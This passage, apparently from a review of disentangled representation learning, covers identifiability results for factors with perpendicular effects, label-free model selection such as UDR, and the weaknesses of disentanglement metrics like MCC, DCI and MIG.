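Other researchers restrict each code to a few possible values. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), for example, two codes with five values each allow 25 combinations, which form a grid. The decoder receives the same number for a given value of a code whatever the other codes are, which encourages that value to keep one meaning. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees would move most of the 25 points off the grid, so the rotated codes are no longer an equally good alternative. *Disentanglement with Factor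 Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) uses one list of values for all the codes and adds a term that encourages the codes to be independent.

*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) looks for the boundaries between values in the data. Suppose red values above 0.3 are common and lower ones rare, whatever the green value. The density of the data then has a sharp edge at 0.3. A smooth transformation can bend this edge but not remove it. If every factor has such edges, they form a grid, and straightening the grid reveals which cell each image belongs to, though not its exact position within the cell. The method allows the factors to be correlated, which is a clear advantage over the older methods.

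Barin Pacela and colleagues' method, Cliff, scored 80.3 out of 100 for disentanglement on 3D Shapes, against 69.7 for β-VAE. They suggest that discrete factors suit people, who divide a continuous range of colours into red, blue and so on. But Cliff places boundaries where the density of the data changes sharply, which may not be where speakers divide the colours. The comparison also has the weakness that Locatello and colleagues warned about, because Barin Pacela and colleagues selected the best settings and seed using the disentanglement score, which is calculated from labels.

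Some new methods bring only small gains. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) added a sparsity term to FactorVAE, which raised the model's score on Cars3D from 0.708 to 0.752 on the FactorVAE metric and from 0.135 to 0.144 on DCI. The scores on the two metrics differ by about 0.6, far more than either improvement.

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, reduced the role of luck in learning features from photographs of faces. They trained reversible networks called normalizing flows, with a penalty that makes different codes change the image in perpendicular directions. Up to 150 features reappeared when they retrained the model with other seeds, compared with at most 16 for tuned β-VAE variants and none for ordinary flows. Some features correspond to familiar concepts, such as head pose and gaze direction. Others are wave-like background patterns that few people would name.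 Because nobody knows the true factors of a photograph, Galperin and Köthe aim only for features that reappear, and they call their interpretations tentative.

### Choosing a run without labels

Agreement between seeds can also be used to test a model's quality. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) assume that disentangled models resemble each other but entangled models do not. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), trains several models with the same settings and different seeds, then compares them in pairs, ignoring the order and sign of the codes. A pair scores highly if each active code in one model matches a single code in the other. A model's final score is the median over its pairs.

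Across the experiments, the UDR ranking correlated with rankings from four labelled metrics at 0.54 on average, or 0.60 when it also compared models with different settings. The labelled metrics correlated with each other at 0.67 on average, so UDR did nearly as well as could be expected. Even five comparisons per model gave useful results. UDR improved on the unsupervised scores that Locatello and colleagues tried.

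Duan and colleagues note that UDR cannot identify a single good model among bad ones, because no other model resembles it. They also note that UDR tends to favour models that find only some of the factors, and that it requires many training runs. Correlated factors may be a further problem. If every run learns "size" and "long feet for their height", UDR will rate the runs highly because they are similar, even though none has a code for height.

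UDR does have one advantage over labelled metrics. A metric with labels for red, green and blue penalises a model that uses hue and saturation, whereas either kind of model can score well on UDR if its runs agree. For the same reason, UDR scores can't be used to identify which of the two a particular user wants.

Later work has not solved the selection problem. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposed another label-free method and described the problem as still open. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) calls it "notoriously difficult" and uses UDR, which was by then six years old. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) offers a new index of how well separated the codes are, but only as a proxy,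 because the index does not measure whether the codes match the real factors. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) still follows the 2019 procedure, using ten seeds and a range of strengths, with labels for the final evaluation.

Even after choosing a good run, someone has to work out what its codes mean. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for videos and other sequences, automates this step because doing it by hand is slow. One version trains a classifier to predict each named factor from the codes, then checks which codes the classifier uses. This version needs labels for all of those factors.

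## The 2026 proof that some unsupervised recovery is possible

The impossibility theorem lets factors affect the data in any way. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon and colleagues count something as a factor only if it changes the data in a direction perpendicular to those of the other factors. They prove that, under some further conditions, the data determine the factors without labels, even when the factors are correlated. Their argument also helps explain why variational autoencoders sometimes find the right axes, which a preference for independent codes cannot explain.

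### Perpendicular effects

An image with 4,096 pixels is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. When one factor changes slightly, the point moves in some direction. The Jacobian of f, the function that turns factors into images, is a table of these movements. It has a row for each pixel and a column for each factor, and the entry ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ is the rate at which pixel i changes as factor j increases. Two columns are perpendicular when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Simon and colleagues' main assumption is that this holds for every pair of factors at every point:

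(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 whenever i ≠ j

Factors that change different pixels, as wall colour and floor colour mostly do, satisfy this automatically. Factors that change the same pixels can also satisfy it if the positive and negative products cancel. For example, moving a round, blurred spot to the right changes many of the same pixels as moving it up, but the products cancel.

With the blue channel switched off, raising red moves a colour patch in the direction (1, 0) and raising green moves it in the direction (0, 1), so the red–green program meets the assumption. The dial program violates it, because its two dials move the colour in perpendicular directions when red and green are both 0.5, but in directions about 130 degrees apart at red 0.9 and green 0.5. A method that enforces the assumption will therefore return red and green. As with linear ICA, this is the wrong answer if the dial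 program painted the patches, which is why the new result is compatible with the impossibility theorem.

### A ball on a field

Perpendicular effects alone do not determine a unique description. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with the position of a ball on a field. Cartesian coordinates give its position along and across the field, while polar coordinates give its distance and direction from a fixed point. Moving the ball away from that point is perpendicular to moving it around the point, so polar coordinates pass the test as well as Cartesian ones.

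The second main assumption is that every combination of factor values can occur. Suppose the field is 100 metres long and 60 metres wide, and we measure the ball's distance and direction from the centre spot. The ball can be 55 metres away towards a corner, but not straight towards a touchline, which is 30 metres away. Distance and direction therefore violate the assumption, but x and y satisfy it, because any x can occur with any y.

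The proof allows correlated factors, because combinations of their values can be rare as long as they occur. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature. High places are usually cold, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. They concede that a real data set may contain no such rooms, in which case the proof offers no guarantee for it.

The shape of the region determines which description the assumptions favour. In shot-put, the shots land in a wedge, perhaps 10 to 20 metres from the thrower. Every distance can occur with every angle, but some pairs of x and y lie outside the wedge, so the assumptions favour distance and angle. This description is useful to the judges, who measure distance. A goalkeeper also cares about the distance and angle to the ball, but on a rectangular field the same assumptions favour x and y.

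### From the corners inwards

The paper has two main propositions. Proposition 1 covers independent factors, at most one of which can be normally distributed. Proposition 2 doesn't require independence, but each factor must have a limited range and every combination of values must be possible. The paper proves in both cases that any two models that meet the conditions and produce the same data have the same factors, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

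Proposition 1 has a short proof for functions that preserve all angles. Once every factor has a uniform distribution, independence means that converting one model's factors into the other's must preserve volumes as well as angles. Such a conversion can only shift, rotate or reflect the factors, so the problem reduces to linear ICA.

The general proof starts from the edges of the region of possible factor values, which is a box after rescaling. The conversion between the two models maps faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. At every point inside the box, each model has a set of perpendicular directions, and a rotation or reflection turns one set into the other. Only one factor varies along an edge, and the two sets have to line up there. Several edges meet at each corner, so the rotation or reflection there does not change when any single factor starts to vary.

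At this step the proof needs a technical condition on joint variation. If the rotation between two models does not change when the factors vary one at a time, it must not change when they vary together. Without this condition, the argument could not exclude two models that match along every edge of the box but rotate relative to each other inside it. The functions are also analytic, so their behaviour around one point determines them everywhere, and the directions that line up at the corner line up throughout the box. Simon and colleagues defend the condition by saying that a purely joint effect would belong to a group of factors rather than to any one of them. That is a reasonable way to define a factor, but the condition compares pairs of models, so it is hard to see how anyone would check it for a real data set.

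The 2026 proof also needs a regularity condition. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) had proved uniqueness for functions that preserve angles. For the wider class of functions whose factors have perpendicular effects, it proved only that no gradual change confined to the inside of the region leads to another solution. It also found cases in this wider class where the solution isn't unique. For example, if x and y are independent standard normal variables, the distance from the centre and the angle are also independent, and both descriptions have perpendicular effects. The regularity condition requires that pushing one factor to the end of its range doesn't cancel the effect of another. This excludes the description by distance and angle, because changing the angle does nothing at distance zero.

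### The 720 models

Simon and colleagues tested the result on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, some independent and some dependent. They trained 720 normalizing flows, half of them with a penalty on the Jacobian:

Σ ln ‖column j‖ − ln |det J|

The left-hand term is the logarithm of the volume of a rectangular box whose sides are as long as the columns. The determinant gives the volume of the slanted box that the columns span. The two volumes are equal only when the columns are perpendicular, and otherwise the penalty is positive. For the dials at red 0.9 and green 0.5, the penalty is about 0.3.

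All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. The constrained flows often came close to perfect recovery and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The table gives the averages for six independent factors, with two kinds of VAE for comparison.

| Model | Correlation with true factors | DCI disentanglement |
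|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The researchers built the data to satisfy their assumptions, so the experiment provides little evidence about photographs. Recovery was also worse with nine factors. In most of the failures, training had folded the region of factor values onto itself. The researchers remedied this by adding another penalty, which uses some prior knowledge of the region's boundary. Computing the full Jacobian at every training step takes too much computation for images, and Simon and colleagues leave finding a less demanding method as an open problem.

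### Why variational autoencoders partly succeed

An ordinary VAE has no explicit penalty on its Jacobian, but a shortcut in the encoder has a similar effect. The shortcut is to make the noise in each code independent of the noise in the others. Researchers usually choose this design, called a diagonal posterior, to save computation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, argued that this choice, together with the noise, pushes the decoder towards changing its output in perpendicular directions for different codes. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a classical method that describes data along perpendicular directions, starting with the one in which the data vary most.

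Suppose one factor changes the image ten times as much per unit as another. If each factor has its own code, the encoder must specify the strong one precisely but can leave the weak one vague. If the codes are rotated by 45 degrees, both partly control the strong factor, so the encoder has to be precise about both, which increases the KL penalty. An encoder with correlated noise could be precise about one combination of the codes and vague about the other, but a diagonal posterior does not allow correlated noise.

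Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, showed that as the noise in the decoder shrinks towards zero, the best value of the VAE objective approaches the log-likelihood minus the same Jacobian penalty that the flows used. With one code per factor, the column lengths in the example are 10 and 1, and the penalty is ln 10 + ln 1 − ln 10 = 0. After the rotation, both columns have length 7.1, and the penalty is about 1.6. The rotated model fits the data equally well but has a lower objective. If both factors moved the image equally far, the rotation would not change the penalty, and the objective would be the same for both sets of axes.

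The proof assumes as many codes as observed values, but models of images usually have far fewer codes than pixels. Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless trained a plain VAE on images of simple shapes and recovered horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour, with correlations between 0.93 and 1. They left out shape and rotation, which they expected to cause trouble. They suspect that they succeeded because they chose data with perpendicular effects, and that the data in the study of 12,000 models mostly lacked this property.

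*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) derives an exact equation linking the encoder's spreads to the decoder's derivatives. The equation encourages perpendicular effects only on average, over the codes that are plausible for an image under the encoder. Allen suggests that this is why disentanglement is so unreliable in practice. A larger β widens the spreads, so the pressure towards perpendicular effects covers a larger region, which may be why β-VAEs often do better than ordinary VAEs. In Allen's test on dSprites, disentanglement broadly rose with β for diagonal posteriors but showed no clear trend when the noise could be correlated.

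In a similar test, Simon and colleagues replaced a β-VAE's diagonal posterior with a normalizing flow, which can represent correlated noise, and kept the pressure towards independent codes. Averaged over ten seeds, the DCI score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The swap also makes the encoder more flexible in other ways, so the test does not perfectly isolate the effect of diagonal noise. But the added flexibility should have made the independent prior easier to match, and disentanglement still got worse.

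Even when the mechanism works, it may not recover the quantities someone had in mind. For the correlated heights and foot lengths in the previous section, a linear VAE with a diagonal posterior learns their sum and difference. Allen counts this as correct in the linear case, since any other choice of axes doesn't affect the distribution of the data.

### Runs that agree with each other

Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, where retrained models agree with each other, from structural identifiability, where they agree with the true factors. The conditions on models are enough for statistical identifiability, as long as some model fits the data. Structural identifiability also requires the process that generated the data to meet the conditions.

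Nelson and colleagues measured the first kind of agreement in existing models. Between two separately trained copies of Pythia, a small language model, the mismatch in representations was 0.219 of their overall width after the best reordering of the codes and 0.150 after the best rotation. ICA, which had no matched examples, reduced the mismatch to 0.202, about a quarter of the possible improvement. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, ICA achieved nearly 60% of the possible improvement.

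Their assumption for structural identifiability, that the process barely distorts distances, fits some simple images. Sliding a white square slightly to the right changes a thin strip of pixels at each side, and the strips have the same area wherever the square is. A larger square has taller strips, so the assumption holds only approximately when size also varies.

Axes can be useful before anyone has named them. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the codes of OpenPhenom, a large model of microscope images of cells. These images vary with the laboratory plate as well as the biology. They then trained classifiers to recognise cells in which researchers had disrupted a particular gene, and tested them on plates not used in training. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a disrupted sample above an untreated one. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.663 with the original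 codes, 0.690 after rescaling them to be uncorrelated, and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation gave 0.679, so the choice of axes made a small difference.

### Human preferences without labels

Another approach is to build in a preference for properties that human concepts share. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) proposes that an interpretable code should affect a consistent part of the image, such as the top of a face for a fringe, and that the change it makes should look simple.

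They added both preferences to a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second cannot tell from real ones. For the first, each code can change the image only inside a learned mask made of a few rectangles. For the second, they generate an image before and after changing one code, and train another network to recover the codes from the two images. Errors on the changed code count for more than other errors, so the generator does best if each code produces a change that is easy to recognise.

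Zhu and colleagues also showed that simplicity can distinguish between rotated codes. They took a model of 3D Shapes with one code for wall colour and one for floor colour, and rotated the two axes. The codes remained independent, but moving along either axis now changed both colours. The total perceptual distance along an axis, measured by an image-recognition network, was lowest when the axes lined up with the two colours. In the earlier example with factors of unequal strength, the column lengths add up to 11 before the rotation and about 14 after it, so the distance test may partly detect the same property that VAEs favour.

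This gives a way to choose among trained models without labels for the factors. On 1,800 models from the study of 12,000, the ranking by perceptual distance had a correlation of 0.44 with the ranking by DCI. The correlation rose to 0.72 among models with more than four active codes, because models that ignore most of the factors can still score well. However, the image-recognition network that measures the distances was trained on photographs that people had labelled, so it may introduce some human categories.

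### Do people divide the world this way?

Simon and colleagues argue that perpendicular influence is closer than statistical independence to how people distinguish concepts. They treat it as part of the definition of a concept, not as something to verify in each data set, but one can still compare it with concepts people already use.

Hue and saturation fail the test. In the HSL scheme, lowering the saturation of golden yellow from 100% to 90% changes its red, green and blue values from (1, 0.8, 0) to (0.95, 0.77, 0.05). Raising its hue from 48° to 54° changes only green, from 0.8 to 0.9. Both changes affect green, and the directions of increasing hue and increasing saturation are 67 degrees apart.

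One could instead define saturation as the distance from the line of greys, hue as the angle around that line, and lightness as the position along it. These three have perpendicular effects, but some combinations cannot occur, since a colour close to white cannot be far from grey. HSL avoids this by measuring saturation relative to the maximum possible at a given lightness, but this makes the effects no longer perpendicular. Each version breaks one of the two main assumptions, whereas red, green and blue satisfy both. Zhu and colleagues accept a similar limit on their method, noting that an unsupervised model cannot determine which colour scheme its user wants.

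Overlapping concepts cause the same problem. Suppose "smiling" changes 100 pixels around the mouth, and "looking happy" changes those pixels in the same way plus another 100 around the eyes. The two directions are then 45 degrees apart. A model with perpendicular effects could have one code for the mouth and one for the eyes, and a viewer would have to combine them to judge happiness. Nested concepts break the second assumption instead, because nothing can be scarlet without being red. Many everyday categories are nested, and people still seem to treat "dog" as a full concept even though every dog is an animal.

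The proof also does not cover categorical factors such as shape, because it requires smooth functions of continuous factors and there is no natural halfway point between a square and a heart.

Finally, whether two effects are perpendicular depends on how the data are stored. Suppose a camera records each patch's red value and the average of its red and green values, instead of red and green separately. The files contain the same information, but raising red now moves the data in the direction (1, 0.5) and raising green moves it in the direction (0, 0.5). These directions are 63 degrees apart, so red and green no longer qualify as factors, although the patches look the same to a person.

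## What disentanglement metrics measure and miss

The comparisons in the last two sections depended on scores that measure how well a model's codes match the known factors of a test data set. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and they do not all measure the same property.

### Holding one factor fixed

To compute the β-VAE score, one picks a factor, such as wall colour, and generates two batches of 64 images in which the wall colour stays the same and everything else varies at random. For each code, one then averages the absolute difference in its value between each image in one batch and its partner in the other. A code for wall colour has an average difference near zero. A linear classifier predicts from these averages which factor stayed fixed, and its accuracy is the score.

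The classifier can succeed even if one factor has no code, because it can recognize that factor by the absence of any code that stays nearly constant. The FactorVAE score avoids this by using only one code from each batch with a fixed factor, the one whose variance is lowest relative to its usual variance. It then predicts the factor that is most often fixed when that code is selected.

A model can score high on this metric even when its codes mix factors heavily. Suppose two independent factors, a and b, have equal variance, and a model's codes are a + 0.5b and b + 0.5a. When a is fixed, the first code keeps 20% of its usual variance and the second keeps 80%, so the first is nearly always the steadier one. When b is fixed, the second is nearly always steadier, so the model scores close to 1. This may partly explain why the Cars3D models in an earlier section scored about 0.7 on the FactorVAE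 metric and only about 0.14 on DCI.

### Tables of codes and factors

Other scores need only labelled images. They start from a table that records how strongly each code is related to each factor, then reduce the table to one number. The mutual information gap (MIG) is

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(v₁ₖ; zₖ) − I(v₂ₖ; zₖ) ] / H(zₖ)

where K is the number of factors, I is mutual information, and v₁ₖ and v₂ₖ are the codes with the highest and second-highest mutual information with factor zₖ. Dividing by H(zₖ), the total information in the factor, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score makes a similar comparison. It measures how accurately each single code predicts a factor, and takes the difference between the best code and the second best.

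DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed together. For each factor, one trains a small predictor, called a probe, on all the codes and records how important each code was to it. Dividing a code's importances by their total gives its shares pᵢⱼ, where i is the code and j the factor. With d factors, the disentanglement scores are

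Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log d, where H(pᵢ) = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

DCI disentanglement = Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ

where wᵢ is the code's share of all the importance in the table. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor instead of each code, and informativeness measures how accurately the probes predict the factors.

With two factors, a code with importances 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325. Dividing by log 2 (0.693) gives 0.47, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.53. A code with importances 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0. These scores depend on how many factors the data set has. With six factors, as in 3D Shapes, the same two codes score 0.82 and 0.61, because the entropy is divided by log 6 instead of log 2. A DCI score of 0.61 on 3D Shapes could therefore mean that every code mixes two factors equally.

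Modularity also examines one code at a time, but it squares the mutual information values, so a code's weak dependence on other factors barely lowers its score. If a code's mutual information with two factors is in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, its modularity is 0.99. A code with equal mutual information with two factors scores 0 when there are only two factors and 0.8 when there are six.

MIG and SAP check whether each factor is concentrated in one code, while DCI disentanglement and modularity check whether each code depends on one factor. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* calls the property behind MIG and SAP compactness, and notes that a representation can have either property without the other. The duplicate codes for Celsius and Fahrenheit are disentangled but not compact. Both get a perfect DCI disentanglement score, but temperature contributes 0 to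 MIG because they reveal it equally well. A representation can also be compact but not disentangled. Suppose factors a and b can each be 0 or 1 and the only informative code is 2a + b. Its value, from 0 to 3, determines both factors, so MIG is 1 and DCI disentanglement is 0.

These scores date from 2017 and 2018 but are still in use. *Decafs* (2026), for example, uses FactorVAE, DCI, SAP and MIG. It computes DCI with random forests as probes, whereas Locatello and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, so DCI values from different papers are not strictly comparable.

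### The mean correlation coefficient

Researchers who work on nonlinear ICA more often use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (1/d) max over π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, v_π(i))|

Here π assigns a different code to each factor, and the maximum selects the assignment with the highest sum of correlations. If two independent factors are rotated by 45 degrees, every factor has a correlation of 0.71 with every code, so MCC is 0.71. An MCC that looks like partial success can therefore occur when two factors are completely mixed.

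*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the name MCC for a different score. It trains a small neural network to predict each factor from each single code, takes the best result for each factor, and averages these results. Because this version has no one-to-one assignment, one code can count for several factors, and the code 2a + b would score 1.

### How far the metrics agree

In the 2019 comparison, Locatello and colleagues checked whether the six scores ranked the same models in the same order. All except Modularity agreed strongly on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, but only mildly on the other data sets. The β-VAE score agreed most closely with the FactorVAE score, and MIG with DCI disentanglement.

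MIG and DCI agree surprisingly well, given that MIG measures compactness and DCI measures disentanglement. *A Sober Look* suggests that the two properties may largely coincide in the representations that VAEs learn. The metrics can still disagree about individual models. They ranked one pair in opposite orders, though both models looked about equally disentangled. The first had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, while the second had 0.33 and 0.94.

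The choice of metric also affects how much the random seed appears to matter. On Cars3D, the training objective and penalty strength together explained 69% of the variance in DCI scores but only 4% of the variance in β-VAE scores. The random seed accounted for the remaining 31% and 96%, respectively.

### Four properties and an electric circuit

Agreement between metrics does not show that they are right. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) constructed codes with a known relation to the factors, rather than training models, and checked whether each metric gave the appropriate score.

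One of their examples is an electric circuit with four factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance. Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms at 0 degrees and rises by 0.4 ohms per degree. At 25 degrees it is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes then gives 11 volts. Anyone who knows the temperature and the current can calculate the resistance and the voltage, so a model with two codes can hold all the information about the four factors.

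Joshi and colleagues propose four properties that a metric should have. The table gives their verdicts on five metrics. R² is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on all the codes can explain, averaged over the factors. *The third pillar of causal analysis?* (2025) introduced a newer score, T-MEX, because of "clear limitations" in the usual metrics.

| Property | MCC | R² | DCI disentanglement | MIG | T-MEX |
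|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between factors does not change the score | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| The score is perfect when the codes hold all the independent factors, and lower when one is missing | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Extra codes do not change the score if the same factors are recovered | No | No | No | No | No |
| Codes with no information score about 0 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

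MCC has none of the four properties, yet it is the most widely used metric. Joshi and colleagues found that of 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI.

### Correlated factors

The codes a + 0.5b and b + 0.5a show how correlation inflates MCC. If a and b have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, each factor's correlation with its own code is

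(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

This gives an MCC of 0.89 when the factors are independent, 0.94 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.99 at ρ = 0.9. The codes are equally mixed in all three cases, but the score rises because b becomes more correlated with a, so a code containing some b still tracks a closely. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for such codes as the correlation approaches 1 or −1.

One exception is the pair of codes from the study of correlated data, "size" and "long feet for their height", which are the sum and difference of height and foot length. When the two measurements have equal variance and are independent, these codes give an MCC of 0.71. At a correlation of 0.8, the MCC falls to 0.63, because the difference is less correlated with either measurement. MCC can therefore overstate or understate the quality of a model trained on correlated data, depending on how its codes mix the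 factors.

DCI disentanglement separates mixed codes from unmixed ones more clearly, but in these tests it fell almost to zero after moderate mixing. A low score therefore does not distinguish a nearly correct model from a very poor one. DCI can also give a perfect model a reduced score. If a model of the circuit has one code for temperature and one for resistance, each code predicts both quantities, and a tree-based probe may divide the importance between them.

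Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. However, the regression can use all the codes at once, so it can undo a rotation. Two codes that blend height and foot length can therefore get a perfect R². The score measures whether the information is present, but not whether each factor has its own code.

### Missing factors

MCC can be perfect even when a model misses most of the factors. If there are ten independent factors and the model has a single code that matches one of them, MCC averages over the one matched pair and gives 1. R² gives about 0.1 in the same case, because the regression cannot predict the other nine.

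*Who Guards the Guardians?* is inconsistent about DCI. It reports that, in an experiment with independent factors, DCI disentanglement declines steadily as factors go missing. But an appendix proves that the score should approach 1, because no code is important for a missing factor, so the factor drops out of the weighted average. The appendix then cites this proof to explain the experiment's results.

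The formula supports the appendix if the importances for a missing factor really are close to zero. Whether they are depends on the software. Common tree-based probes rescale each factor's importances to add up to 1, even when the predictions are worthless. If a missing factor's importance is then spread evenly over the codes, the score for ten factors would be about 0.86 with nine perfect codes, 0.35 with five, and 0 with one. This may explain the steady decline. Either way, DCI disentanglement should be reported with informativeness, which does fall when a factor is missing.

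When a factor is redundant, leaving it out of a representation should not lower the score. R² and DCI met this requirement when the factor was a function of one other factor, as resistance is of temperature, but not when it depended on two, as voltage depends on current and resistance. In the second case, the probes did not find the relationship, so a model that had lost no information got a lower score. A regression could in principle learn to multiply current by resistance, so better probes or more data might solve this problem.

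### More codes than factors

Some factors are easier to represent with several codes. An angle, such as an object's orientation or a hue, jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, but its sine and cosine change smoothly, and both are needed to determine the angle. MCC allows only one code per factor, so representations of this kind scored about 0.85. When Joshi and colleagues divided each factor among ten codes, MCC fell to about 0.65, even though every factor was still fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1.

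DCI had the opposite problem with codes that mix all the factors. Its score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were no less mixed. A model could therefore appear more disentangled simply because it has more codes. This problem is most serious for methods that produce very long lists of features, such as the sparse autoencoders used on language models.

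### Scores for pure noise

To test the last property, Joshi and colleagues replaced the codes with random numbers. MCC was 0.83 when the number of codes equaled the number of factors and was half the number of samples. With a tenth as many codes as samples, MCC was still about 0.3. R² stayed close to 0 because it is calculated on data that were not used to fit the regression.

MCC fails here because it searches for the best match. With n samples, unrelated quantities typically correlate by chance at around 1/√n, and the largest of these correlations grows with the number of codes. Joshi and colleagues estimate that with m codes, noise scores at least roughly √(2 ln m / n).

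They conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever the number of codes exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. Their formula suggests that this ratio alone doesn't determine reliability. It gives 0.48 for ten codes and 20 samples but only 0.05 for 4,096 codes and 8,192 samples, although the ratio is the same. Their figure of 0.83 is also far above the formula's 0.48, so it is probably best treated as a warning about very small samples. The effect is still large enough to matter in ordinary use. The formula gives 0.13 for 64 codes and 500 samples, and 0.20 for 4,096 codes from a language model and 400 samples.

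All these tests used artificial codes and did not cover categorical factors such as shape. They show that the failures can happen, but not how often they happen with trained models.

### Who chose the factors?

Even a metric with all four properties would still compare the codes with a list of factors that somebody chose. The colour patches from the first section show how much depends on that list. Suppose a model has one code each for red, green and blue, and the three channels are independent and uniform. One researcher labels the patches with their channel values, and another labels the same patches with whiteness and blackness. With plenty of data, the model's scores would be:

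| Labels | DCI disentanglement | MIG | MCC | R², flexible regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whiteness, blackness | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |

The zeros follow from symmetry. Whiteness is the smallest of the three channel values, so every code is equally informative about it, and there is no gap between the best code and the second best. Each code is also equally important for whiteness and blackness, and DCI scores that even mixture as 0. The model is the same in both rows, but its perfect scores in the top row are of no use to someone who thinks in terms of pale and dark colours.

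R² is 1 in both rows because a flexible regression can calculate whiteness from the three channels. Unlike the other scores, it does not depend on which list the researcher picked and does not measure whether any single code matches a concept.

Disentanglement metrics can also miss when a code mixes a listed factor with an unlisted property. In the coloured version of dSprites, for example, the program multiplies each colour channel by a random number between 0.5 and 1, but colour is not a listed factor. A code that mixes an object's size with its redness can therefore have perfect DCI disentanglement, because size is the only listed factor it predicts. Anyone who read the code as "size" would mistake a change in redness for a change in size. Work on concept leakage, covered in a later section, tries to measure this kind of extra information.

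A perfect score therefore means that the codes agree with the benchmark's list. Showing that they also match a person's concepts requires other evidence, such as tests with people or causal measures of alignment.

### What a careful evaluator should report

The checklist in *Who Guards the Guardians?* starts with the numbers of codes, factors and samples, since no score can be interpreted without them. The evaluator should also calculate every metric on random codes of the same size. If random codes score 0.3, a trained model's 0.4 is not impressive. This baseline is more informative than a fixed limit on the ratio of codes to samples, because it measures the ratio's effect on scores in the actual experiment. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, MCC usually stabilized by about 100 samples, while DCI needed at least 500.

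The evaluator should then say whether the factors are independent, correlated or redundant. MCC, DCI and R² are reliable when the factors are independent and each has one code. When the factors are correlated, R² is the safest of the three, but a claim that each factor has its own code needs further evidence, such as the full table of importances. When there are more codes than factors, Joshi and colleagues advise using several metrics and comparing the model with one that has as many codes as factors.

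The checklist doesn't cover how the factors were chosen. An evaluator making a claim about human concepts should also report who chose the labels, why, and which visible properties the labels leave out. Where a second description is available, as with whiteness and blackness, scoring the same model against both would show how much the result depends on which description is used.

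## Matching a particular person's vocabulary

A benchmark's list of factors stands in for what people know about the data. Marconato and colleagues instead compare a model's codes with one person's concepts. Their framework treats the person as a second observer of the same images. The model and the person can communicate if the person's names for the concepts also fit the codes.

### Changing one factor by force

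The framework relies on interventions, which set one quantity to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. Suppose a toy factory paints most of its cubes red and most of its balls blue. Colour and shape are then correlated, but repainting a cube does not turn it into a ball. Marconato and colleagues call such factors disentangled despite the correlation, because intervening on one does not change the other.

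We can test codes similarly by holding one factor at a fixed value, forcing the other factors to different values, and checking whether the code's distribution changes. If it never does, the code depends on at most that one factor. Expected maximal post-interventional disagreement (EMPIDA) is the largest change that the other factors can cause at each value of the fixed factor, averaged over those values. A representation is disentangled if every code has an EMPIDA of zero for at least one factor.

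For example, suppose size and brightness vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a code equals the size plus half the brightness. When the size is 0.4, the code averages 0.65. Forcing the brightness to 1 raises the average to 0.9, and forcing it to 0 lowers it to 0.4. If we measure change by the difference in averages, EMPIDA is 0.25 for size and 0.5 for brightness. Neither is zero, so the code is entangled.

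Interventions avoid some of the problems that correlated factors cause for ordinary metrics. A code for height predicts foot length, but it does not change when only foot length changes. But someone has to make these changes, which is easier with generated images than with photographs. A program can draw a tall person with small feet, while a collection of photographs may contain very few such people.

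### The name transfer game

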